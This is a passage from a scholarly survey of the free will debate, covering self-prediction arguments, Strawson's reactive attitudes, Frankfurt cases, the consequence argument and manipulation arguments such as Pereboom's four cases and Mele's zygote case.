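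Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider who can simulate other deciders, including herself. Any general method she uses to forecast her own decisions must sometimes take longer than making them. He concludes that people usually can't forecast their own decisions faster than they can make them, but the proof shows only that every general method is sometimes too slow. Lloyd's own lunches are a good counterexample to his conclusion. At a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

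Ismael thinks the argument doesn't need to appeal to computing. Even if a woman had a very fast simulation of herself, she could look at its result and then do something else.

### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its state after many steps much faster than by running through them. A clock's second hand is reducible, because one can find its position after a million ticks by dividing a million by sixty and taking the remainder. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term in the 1980s, and some have used the idea to explain why deterministic agents seem free.

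Lloyd's theorem is weaker than irreducibility. It shows that for any forecaster, there is some decider whose choice it can't predict faster than the decider makes it, whereas a process is irreducible only if no forecaster can predict its result faster than the process produces it. Nobody has shown that human decisions are irreducible, and Lloyd's choice of lunch is a clear example of one that wasn't.

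*Free agency and determinism* (2021), which restates Lloyd's argument, looks for a definition of "computational sourcehood". Roughly, a process is the source of its behaviour if any successful prediction has to reproduce the process. This might distinguish a person from an object pushed around by outside forces. But earlier causes could still have produced the process, so it would not make her the *ultimate* source of her acts, which many incompatibilists require.

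### Feeling free and having control

Lloyd offers his results mainly as an explanation of why people feel free. He proposes four questions for a decider to ask itself, asking whether it makes decisions, whether a computer could simulate the steps by which it makes them, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anything that honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails this test because it can't model itself. Lloyd thinks that a phone's operating system could pass if someone programmed it to answer questions about itself. He accepts that incompatibilists can regard this belief in free will as an illusion.

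Others explain the feeling of freedom differently. Ismael says it arises because people can defy any forecast they hear and can't be wrong about what they are deciding at the moment they decide it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, suggested in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) that even a deterministic mechanism has to consider several actions as if each were open before it picks one, and that people can observe themselves doing this. These explanations fit some ordinary cases better than Lloyd's does. For example, a man who never drinks knows before he reaches the restaurant that he won't order alcohol, and he presumably feels no less free than a man who can't make up his mind.

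Whatever explains the feeling, being unable to predict an outcome does not give an agent control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the fear of determinism to the fear of being a marionette. People fear the strings, whether or not anyone can predict how they will move. A marionette that could never guess its next movement would still be controlled by them. Roulette balls are also unpredictable, and every forecast entered into the red and green box turns out wrong, but nobody holds the balls or the box responsible for anything.

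Rummens and Cuypers, who agree that unpredictability is not enough for freedom, conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts they learn about. This control is closer to what responsibility requires, because a person who has it can accept or defy a forecast depending on her reasons, while the box can only defy it. Suppose a colleague warns the hiring manager that she is about to turn the applicant down because of his race. She might reread the file and make him an offer. The warning gives her more control because she can treat it as a reason to look again, even if the colleague foresaw exactly how she would react. Without the warning, her inability to predict herself gives her no control over the influence of his race on her decision.

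Responsibility doesn't require unpredictability. List argues that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others can understand. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know what sort of drink he will order, but the choice is still his. Maynard Smith insisted that he wrote his review of Popper of his own free will, and then said a psychologist might attribute it to his respect for Popper, his wish to distance himself from Popper's views on free will, and his bank balance. An honest cashier is more predictable than one who might steal, and she deserves at least as much credit.

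Takács disagrees, holding that an act is free only if no predictor, even in theory, could calculate it in advance. But she assumes this claim rather than deriving it from the paradox, and cases like List's are a good reason to reject it. Libertarians don't need it, because they can say that nothing settled which drink List would order and still accept that his friends were right to bet on a soft drink.

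## Resentment, alternative possibilities and the fixed past, 1962 to 1983

P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that responsibility rests on reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and that determinism is no threat to them. People resent slights that they saw coming, and they feel grateful to friends who are always kind. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. Van Inwagen (1975) argued in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* that nobody can do otherwise if determinism is true, so a compatibilist about responsibility who accepts his argument needs a conclusion like Frankfurt's.

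### Strawson on resentment

Strawson wanted to reconcile two camps he called optimists and pessimists. The optimists were compatibilists who, like Schlick, justified blame and punishment by their effects on conduct. The pessimists thought this left out desert, and that people could deserve blame only if determinism was false. Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he thought the missing element was a familiar fact about human feelings.

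If someone treads on a man's hand, it hurts about as much whether she did it by accident or out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show in their actions. People feel indignation when someone wrongs a third person, and guilt when they have done wrong themselves. All these attitudes express a demand that people treat each other with reasonable regard.

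An *excuse*, such as "She didn't know" or "He was pushed", shows that someone who caused an injury still met this demand. Others can resent that person for other acts, but have no reason to resent him for this one. An *exemption*, as later writers call it, is a reason to suspend resentment towards the person himself, at least for a while. He may be a small child, have severe delusions or be acting on a hypnotist's suggestion.

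People tend to take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* towards someone they exempt. They think about how to manage, treat or avoid him. They may pity him, and even love him in some ways, but they can't quarrel with him, only pretend to. In ordinary relationships, people take the *participant attitude* towards each other instead. They can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, out of curiosity or to rest from a difficult relationship, but Strawson thought nobody could keep it up for long.

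Strawson argued that determinism neither excuses people nor exempts them from responsibility. It doesn't imply that everyone who hurts somebody does so by accident, in ignorance or for an overriding reason, which would require universal goodwill. Nor does it imply that everyone is deranged or childish, because abnormality can't be universal. Children become responsible by degrees as they grow up, but nobody supposes that their behaviour gradually becomes less determined.

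Strawson found it practically inconceivable that a belief in determinism could persuade people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, all the time. If people did have the choice, he said, they should make it by asking whether human life would be richer or poorer as a result. The answer doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

Strawson accepted that blame affects conduct but added, against the optimists, that "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." The rejected applicant resents the hiring manager because she failed to give him the regard she owed him, not in order to improve her. "I didn't realise" is a weak excuse, because her ignorance of her own motive doesn't show that she gave him that regard.

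### Whether resentment could be natural and still unfair

A practice that people can't give up may still be unfair. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, distinguishes being prone to resentment from being justified in any particular instance of it. If people discovered that somebody was secretly controlling everyone's behaviour, they would still be prone to resentment, but they might no longer be justified in resenting anyone. Russell thinks people could probably drop resentments they had come to see as unjustified. If they couldn't, he thinks that would be disturbing but wouldn't make the resentments justified.

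Russell also finds a gap in Strawson's account of exemptions. Children and deluded people are exempt because they lack certain capacities, and everyone could lack a capacity, even though not everyone can be abnormal. If everyone went blind, blindness would be normal, but people still couldn't see. Sceptics think everyone lacks a capacity that deserving blame requires, and Strawson says too little about the relevant capacities to refute them.

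The philosopher Rajendra Prasad pointed out a simpler flaw in 1995, as De Mesel recounts in *Taking the Straight Path* (2022). Strawson had shown at most that determinism doesn't imply that any of the usual excuses or exemptions applies. But determinism might itself be a reason against resentment. Strawson could rule this out by adding that only the usual excuses and exemptions count against resentment, but then he would be assuming what he had to prove.

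Strawson conceded the point in a reply in the same volume and argued for compatibilism directly. In the sense that matters, he said, someone could have done otherwise if nothing compelled her to act as she did and she had the means and the opportunity to do something else. Ideally, she also knew what she was doing and chose it in light of her beliefs and preferences. He thought all this was compatible with every event having a cause.

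Some philosophers think Strawson's original argument was better than this exchange suggests. In Hieronymi's reading (*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, 2020), it rests on a picture of what moral demands are, not on what people are psychologically unable to give up. Roughly, people fit their demands to what people are ordinarily like, so a fact about everyone couldn't show that everyone is exempt. McGeer reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist, which would let him justify the whole practice of holding people responsible by the good it does.

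R. Jay Wallace, whose theory Russell describes, answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand if she can grasp moral reasons and control what she does in light of them. Determinism takes away neither capacity. This is probably the most promising reply, since Wallace specifies which capacities matter. But an incompatibilist will ask whether it is fair to blame someone who had these capacities but could not have used them differently. De Mesel reports that John Martin Fischer pressed a similar point against Strawson in 2014. Strawson lists "He couldn't help it" as an excuse, and if determinism is true, that may be true of everyone.

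### Frankfurt's unused device

People often excuse themselves by saying "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that they seem to rely on a general principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act unless she could have done something else.

Frankfurt thought that this principle owed some of its appeal to a confusion about coercion. In his view, coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did. A man who gives in to a terrible threat is not to blame, and because he also could not have done otherwise, people may conclude that this inability is what excuses him. But suppose that a man has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a harsh penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to move him, but he ignores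 it and acts for his original reasons. Frankfurt thought that this man is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

A critic could say that this man was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore imagined someone called Black who could remove every alternative. In a version from *Responsibility and Control*, Black is a neurosurgeon who tampers with the brain of his patient, Jones, while removing a tumour. With a device of this kind, the case runs as follows:

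1. Black wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate, but would rather not interfere unless he has to.
2. The device watches for a sign that Jones is about to decide to vote for someone else. If the sign appears, the device will make Jones decide to vote for Black's candidate, and do it.
3. Jones knows nothing about this. He thinks about the election and votes for Black's candidate for reasons of his own.
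4. The sign never appears, so the device does nothing.

Jones could not have voted for anyone else. Yet he seems exactly as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the device, because it had no influence on what he did. Frankfurt noted that a machine or some natural force could play Black's part.

Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the sole reason he acted as he did. In a deterministic world, a person might be unable to do otherwise and still act as he does because he really wants to. Frankfurt later developed this idea into a theory of higher-order desires.

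Even if Frankfurt is right that Jones is responsible for the vote, determinism could still rule out responsibility. The device makes Jones's vote unavoidable without helping to produce it, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature make a choice unavoidable by producing it. Frankfurt's case therefore doesn't refute the argument that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her acts.

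### The sign that Black relies on

Jones could still have shown the sign, a small alternative that *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses as a "flicker of freedom". The obvious answer is that this alternative is too slight to matter. Frankfurt suggested that the sign might be a twitch that always appears on Jones's face when he is about to decide in a particular way. People don't choose such a twitch and couldn't earn credit for it.

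David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet raised a harder problem about the sign's reliability. If its absence guarantees that Jones will vote for Black's candidate, then something has settled his decision before he makes it. The case then assumes that determinism is true at the crucial moment, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If its absence doesn't guarantee this, Jones can still decide to vote for someone else after the device has checked for the sign, when it is too late to stop him, so he has a real alternative.

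The main reply has been to redesign the case. Derk Pereboom imagined a man, Joe, who is tempted to claim a tax deduction he knows is illegal. Only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he first gave them a certain amount of attention. He can do that whenever he likes, though it wouldn't guarantee that he'd be honest. Joe doesn't know that a device in his brain will make him cheat if he gives moral reasons that much attention. He never does, and he cheats without the device intervening.

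Nothing forced Joe to decide as he did, because he was free to think harder about it. But he could not have decided to be honest, because the device would have activated first. If he had thought harder, the device would have forced him to cheat, so he would not have been to blame. He had no idea of this, and Pereboom argues that an alternative can't make someone responsible if he couldn't have known that it would spare him blame.

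Critics reply that Joe is really to blame for not thinking harder, which he could have done. But most people would blame him for the cheating as well. His case makes it hard to insist that responsibility always requires an alternative to the act itself, though someone who traces all his blame to his earlier inattention can still keep a version of the principle.

### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

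Van Inwagen asked whether anyone in a deterministic world could do otherwise. He described a judge who can spare a condemned man by raising his hand at a certain time. The judge isn't paralysed, drugged or under pressure. He thinks it over calmly and keeps his hand down, and the man dies.

Let P₀ describe the state of the whole world at some moment before the judge was born, let L state all the laws of physics, and let P describe the state of the whole world at T. Van Inwagen says that a person can "render" a statement false if he is able to bring about conditions that would be enough to make it false. He then argues:

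1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he was able to raise his hand, he was able to render P false.
4. If P₀ and L entail P, anyone able to render P false was also able to render the combined statement "P₀ and L" false, because true premises can't entail a falsehood.
5. If the judge was able to render "P₀ and L" false, he was able to render L false, because P₀ is a truth about the time before he was born.
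6. He was not able to render L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he was not able to raise his hand.

To support step 5, van Inwagen supposes it is true that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can do nothing about the Armada, so he can render this conjunction false only if he can visit Alaska. To support step 6, he imagines a physicist who can build a machine that would push protons past the speed of light, but never builds it. Nothing ever goes faster than light in this example, but "nothing goes faster than light" is not a law, because the physicist could have falsified it.

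The judge passes Moore's test, since he would have raised his hand if he had chosen to. Van Inwagen answers that if Moore's reading of "was able to" makes a step in the argument false, the reading is wrong, because he has defended each step without relying on any analysis of ability.

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen gave a shorter version in symbols, which Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out. "□p" means that p is necessarily true, and "p → q" means "if p, then q". "Np" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The argument uses two rules of inference:

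- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, or about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

Beta looks very plausible. If nobody has a choice about whether a flood will reach a village, or about whether the village will be ruined if it does, then nobody seems to have a choice about whether the village will be ruined. With P now standing for any truth at all, such as that the judge kept his hand down, the argument goes:

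| Step | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| □((P₀ & L) → P) | Necessarily, if the past and the laws are as they are, P is true | Determinism |
| □(P₀ → (L → P)) | The same claim, rearranged | Logic |
| N(P₀ → (L → P)) | Nobody has a choice about that | Alpha |
| NP₀ | Nobody has a choice about the remote past | Premise |
| N(L → P) | Nobody has a choice about whether P is true if the laws are as they are | Beta |
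| NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| NP | Nobody has a choice about P | Beta |

### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. They started from agglomeration, the rule that N(p & q) follows from Np and Nq. Anyone who accepts alpha and beta has to accept this rule too. Since p → (q → (p & q)) is a necessary truth, nobody has a choice about it, by alpha. Applying beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

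But agglomeration fails for a coin that nobody tossed but someone could have. The coin didn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. Yet someone did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. Alpha seems beyond doubt, so beta must be invalid.

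Van Inwagen responded by changing what N means. He calls a truth *untouchable* if no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, if she had done it, the truth *might* have been false. Let Up mean "p is an untouchable truth". In the repaired beta, Uq follows from Up and U(p → q). The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if someone had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so it isn't an untouchable truth that it didn't land heads.

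An untouchable truth would still hold if people did any of the things they are able to do. If both p and p → q would still hold whatever people did, then so would q. Hausmann formalizes this reasoning and proves that the repaired rule follows from standard principles of counterfactual reasoning, so compatibilists probably shouldn't rest their case on disputing the argument's logic. But the repair also makes the premises stronger. Van Inwagen must now hold that nobody has ever been able to do anything such that the laws might have been different if she had done it.

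### Lewis on local miracles

David Lewis had already rejected that claim in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He asked what would have happened if someone in a deterministic world had raised a hand that he actually kept still. Applied to the judge, his answer is that the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before T. Then a small event contrary to the actual laws, such as a few extra neurons firing, would have led the judge to raise his hand. Lewis called this event a divergence miracle. It would be a miracle only relative to the actual laws, not all of which would have been laws if it had happened.

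Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, either by an act that itself violates the law or by one that causes a violation, as in the case of the physicist's protons. He held only that the judge was able to raise his hand, and that if he had, a law would have been broken beforehand. The act itself would have been ordinary, and the violation would have been among its causes rather than its effects.

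According to Lewis, van Inwagen's talk of rendering statements false blurs this difference. If rendering a statement false means only that it would have been false had the judge raised his hand, then step 6 is wrong, because L would have been false. If it means that his act, or something his act caused, would have made the statement false, then step 5 is wrong. His raised hand would have made "P₀ and L" false, because it is inconsistent with that conjunction, but the earlier miracle would have made L false.

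Helen Beebee objected in 2003 that nothing guarantees the miracle would come before the act. If the judge's act could itself be the miracle, Lewis would have to grant him the incredible power after all. In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) argue more generally that people ordinarily think the actual laws limit what they can do, and that it is counterintuitive to say someone can act in ways that those laws and the past rule out. Other compatibilists keep the laws fixed and say that the past would have been different if the judge had acted differently, but this is counterintuitive for a similar reason.

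Lewis showed that compatibilists don't have to credit anyone with magical powers, but not that the judge was able to raise his hand. Someone who thinks people are able to do only what is consistent with the actual past and laws can accept everything Lewis says about what would have happened and still deny that the judge had this ability.

### List on options at the level of psychology

List has looked for a way to keep alternative possibilities without paying this price. In work published in 2014 and 2019, he argues that an agent can have several options even if physics is deterministic, because physics and psychology describe the world in different amounts of detail. No two psychological states can differ without some physical difference, but many physical states can amount to the same psychological state. "Undecided", for example, fits a great many arrangements of the particles in the judge's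 brain:

| | Physical state before T | Psychological state before T | Physical state at T | Psychological state at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | X1 | Undecided | X2 | Decides to keep his hand down |
| Another possible history | Y1 | Undecided | Y2 | Decides to raise his hand |

Under the laws of physics, X1 always leads to X2, and Y1 always leads to Y2. But the judge is undecided in both histories, so his psychological state before T can lead to either decision. List concludes that both decisions really were open to the judge, and didn't just seem open because we don't know the physical details. Psychologists and decision theorists explain what people do by describing the options people choose among, and List thinks we have good reason to believe something is real if the best theories in a field can't do without it. He thinks the consequence argument rests on a category mistake,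 because it puts statements about physics into claims about what an agent has a choice about.

Cyr and Gilley reply that the judge was actually in state X1. Given the actual past and the laws of physics, he had to end up in X2, and anyone in X2 has decided to keep his hand down. He could have decided otherwise only if he had started in Y1, which would mean a different past. They compare him to a video game player who seems able to bring about either of two outcomes. If she learned that the running code allows only one, she would rightly conclude that she had no real alternative, even if different code could have produced the same picture on her screen.

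They also deny that there is any category mistake. We can sensibly ask whether someone has a choice about whether an electron is in a particle collider, since she may be able to put one there by pressing a button. And if nobody has a choice about the physical facts that fix what the judge decides, nobody has a choice about what he decides.

List could reply that ordinary claims about what people can do never hold every particle fixed. When someone asks whether the judge could have raised his hand, she wants to know about his health, his legal powers and his state of mind. This is a good reason for psychologists to talk about options in List's way. But List would then hold fixed less than the whole past, as some older compatibilists did, and Cyr and Gilley say he would have to defend this. An incompatibilist can accept the psychologists' way of talking and still doubt that options in this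 sense are enough for the judge to deserve blame.

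## Acting from reasons, and the objection from manipulation, 1971 to 2014

Compatibilists who think that responsibility doesn't require alternative possibilities have to say what it does require. Frankfurt answered, roughly, that a responsible agent acts on a desire she wants to act on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that her act comes from a process in her that can respond to reasons. In the manipulation argument, incompatibilists object that somebody could engineer a person to meet either condition, and that a determined agent is no more responsible than that person would be.

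### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, began with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A person's "will", in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. When she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a "second-order volition".

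Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, so that he understands them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

Frankfurt compared three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The first hates his craving, struggles against it and always loses. He wants to be moved by a different desire, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called such an agent a "wanton", and thought that all animals and very young children are wantons. The third addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

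None of the three has free will in Frankfurt's sense, because none is free to have a different will. But the third takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, partly because he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt thought all this could be true whether or not determinism is true. He also thought that if somebody had deliberately made this man an addict, both of them could be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light.

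The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires. A person could be as indifferent to them as the wanton is to his cravings, and it isn't clear why they should represent him better than his other desires do. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has no further question to settle about what he wants. Watson thought that the explanation then depended on the commitment rather than on the higher-order desires. He proposed instead that people act freely when they act on what they value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. David Velleman asked in turn why a person's values should represent her.

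Watson also pointed out that Frankfurt said nothing to rule out people like the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to want what they want.

### JoJo

*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf, 1987) gave this worry its best-known form. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who keeps the boy at his side and gives him a special education. JoJo grows up admiring everything his father does. As an adult, he has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he reflects on his desires he is entirely happy with them. He meets Frankfurt's condition about as well as anyone could, but Wolf doubted that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

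Wolf thought JoJo isn't responsible because he lacks sanity, in an extended sense that includes being able to tell right from wrong. He didn't create the self he acts from, but that doesn't set him apart from sane people, because nobody creates herself. Sane people can, however, recognise some of their faults and correct them.

Wolf presented her verdict on JoJo as the one people reach before they do any philosophy. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, reported that experiments on people's reactions to JoJo didn't seem to support this. Her view also has the awkward consequence that some of the cruellest people are not to blame for anything they do, because they are unable to see that cruelty is wrong.

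### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza developed a more exact theory that distinguishes two kinds of control. An agent has *regulative control* if she really could have done something else, and *guidance control* if she steers what she actually does, whether or not she could have done anything else. Fischer explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006) that, on their view, responsibility requires only guidance control, so they don't need to settle whether determinism rules out alternative possibilities.

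A person has guidance control of an act if the mechanism that produces it is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that actually leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza test this process rather than the whole person because the unused device in Frankfurt's example leaves Jones unable to vote differently, while his own deliberation could still respond to many reasons.

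Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definition of moderate responsiveness, which has two parts:

1. The mechanism is *regularly receptive* to reasons. There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do something else, and she recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
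2. The mechanism is *weakly reactive* to reasons. There is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do something else, and she does something else for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini use the example of someone who buys a $50 ticket to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose she would have recognized that $5 million or more was too much to pay, and that she shouldn't buy the ticket if she owed the money to a friend. Suppose also that if the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have decided not to buy it for that reason. Her deliberation then passes both parts of the test.

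A second buyer would also have seen that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was, and nothing about him makes sense of this. His deliberation fails the first part because it picks up reasons in no understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he isn't responsible for buying his ticket, even at $50.

The second part of the test is deliberately much easier to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Matilda, who enjoys a dance so much that she keeps waltzing after hearing that her mother is badly hurt and needs her. She knows she ought to stop. She would stop for $1,000 or more, so her deliberation can move her to act on at least some reasons, and she is responsible for ignoring her mother. If responsibility required people to act on every good reason they recognised, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza think that anyone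 who can react to one reason can react to any.

This last claim is hard to believe. Alfred Mele described a man called Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house for ten years. He would run out if the house were on fire, so he passes the test, but he hardly seems responsible for missing a wedding next door. Fischer replies that he could require more reactivity without giving up the rest of the theory, though he admits it might be hard to say exactly how much.

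Todd and Tognazzini found a problem with receptivity too. They imagine a man, Tony, who can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't see this about one particular person. He slaps that person to amuse a friend. His deliberation is receptive to a wide range of reasons, so he meets the receptivity condition, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't have recognised. They recommend also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act. This is probably the best solution, but it would also excuse JoJo.

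Michael McKenna and Paul Russell noticed that the theory has an odd result if determinism is true. Matilda would then ignore her mother every time if the past and the laws stayed the same. Her ability to react to reasons is shown by how she would respond to a bribe, but people blame her for how she responded to her mother. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that we always test abilities by varying the circumstances. For example, we find out whether a car can do ninety by pressing the accelerator harder rather than repeating yesterday's drive.

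It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism. The process behind the hiring manager's decision was responsive to reasons if it was her ordinary deliberation, but if it was an unnoticed reaction to the applicant's race, perhaps no reason would have altered it. Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples to decide such questions. Ishtiyaque Haji has proposed a rule of holding fixed the desire that led to the act, what gave that desire its strength, and the agent's values.

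### Making the mechanism one's own

A scientist might install a mechanism that responds to reasons in someone's brain overnight. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the mechanism be the agent's own, and they think people acquire ownership by "taking responsibility" as they grow up. To do this, the agent has to see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target of resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes, and base both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. The last condition rules out beliefs that someone has implanted.

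The second of these conditions seems to excuse people too easily. Mele imagined Phil, an otherwise normal man who becomes convinced by philosophical arguments that nobody is a fair target of resentment. The theory as it stands implies that Phil is no longer responsible for what he does. Fischer is willing to drop the condition. The remaining conditions would require an agent to know that her choices make a difference and to have good evidence for it.

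### Pereboom's four cases

The simplest manipulation argument has two premises. The first is that a person who meets all the compatibilist's conditions because somebody has tampered with her isn't responsible. The second is that determinism would make everyone like her in every way that matters. Derk Pereboom made the second premise harder to resist by working up to it through a gradual series of cases. In each case, a man named Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Plum wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and his reasoning would have responded to different reasons.

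1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and produce each of his thoughts and decisions as he has it, including the decision to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he will later reason selfishly and kill White. They then leave him alone, and he seems to live a normal life.
3. Plum's family and community indoctrinate him so thoroughly in childhood that he grows up to reason selfishly and kills White.
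4. Nobody manipulates Plum. He grows up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to reason selfishly and kill White.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. It shouldn't matter whether the scientists do their work as Plum acts or decades earlier, so he isn't responsible in the second case either. It also shouldn't matter whether electronics or a strict upbringing shaped him, so he isn't responsible in the third. Pereboom argues that the best explanation of all three verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did. Such causes also determine what he does in the fourth case, and would determine what everyone does if determinism held.

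The first case is the weakest, because a man whose every thought is produced by someone else's equipment may hardly count as reasoning at all. That would explain why he isn't responsible without appealing to determinism. Pereboom later changed the case so that the scientists press a button once, just before Plum starts to think about White, and make him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would have.

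### Mele's zygote argument

Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a case in which nobody interferes with an existing person. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and complete present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, and she works out that if she creates a zygote with a particular structure in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man whose act brings the event about. The man, Ernie, has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks rationally about the act, decides that it is for the best and does it.

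The argument has two premises:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't free or responsible.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how an ordinary zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible. Mele doesn't quite accept this conclusion, but the argument keeps him from endorsing compatibilism.

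### Accepting responsibility or finding a difference

Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for the choices the character leads to. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances include someone else's plans.

This is consistent, but hard to accept when the change is sudden. Mele described two very different women, Ann and Beth. Someone brainwashes Beth overnight, making her a near-perfect psychological copy of Ann. The next day both women do the same thing for the same reasons. Most people would hesitate to blame Beth as they would blame Ann, though the only difference between them lies in the past.

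Many compatibilists therefore think that responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares responsibility on this view to sunburn, since a burn that looks the same under a microscope is not a sunburn unless the sun caused it. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is historical in this way, and Beth fails it because she never took responsibility for the process she now acts from. Haji requires that a person's values be authentic, which rules out the values of a child whose parents beat her into being sweet, because she had no chance to assess them. Mele requires that nobody instilled the agent's values in a way that bypassed her ability to evaluate them.

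These requirements handle Beth's case well but Plum's poorly, because Pereboom can stipulate that the scientists' program takes Plum through every stage of growing up, including coming to see himself as a fair target of blame. Ernie's case shows the problem even more clearly, since he has an ordinary childhood and forms his values by thinking about them.

Fischer's answers have changed. At one point he held that Plum is responsible in the first three cases but, because of the manipulation, not blameworthy. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses a later answer. On that answer, Plum isn't responsible in the first case, where he doesn't own the mechanism, but can be responsible in the second, where the scientists do all their work at the start of his life. Pereboom compares the second case to Leibniz's belief that God determined everything at the creation. Many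 religious people have thought that human beings could still be responsible in such a world.

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer defends this kind of answer by changing the story of Ernie's conception. John and Mary don't want a child, but their contraception fails and they have Ernie. The universe is still deterministic, and thirty years later this Ernie reasons well and does exactly what Diana's Ernie does. Fischer sees no reason to deny that this Ernie is responsible. If the two men and their lives are exactly alike, it is hard to see how someone's intention before their birth could make only one of them responsible.

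Some compatibilists think Diana's intention does make the difference, because it turns Ernie into her instrument. But Pereboom has pointed out that a machine that formed by chance and had the same effects as his scientists would seem to excuse Plum just as well.

So compatibilists have good grounds to excuse Beth, but they should probably accept that Ernie is responsible. This is a smaller sacrifice than it first appears, because an incompatibilist who says that neither version of Ernie is responsible is relying on a judgment about ordinary people in a deterministic world, which the argument was meant to establish.

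### Galen Strawson's regress

Someone can think Ernie isn't responsible without thinking that determinism is the reason. Mickelson argues that the problem is constitutive luck, which is luck in what sort of person one is. Ernie didn't create himself, and people in a world without determinism wouldn't have created themselves either.

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, had already turned this thought into an argument that nobody is ever truly responsible, whether or not determinism is true. (He is the son of P. F. Strawson, who had defended resentment.) Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

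1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
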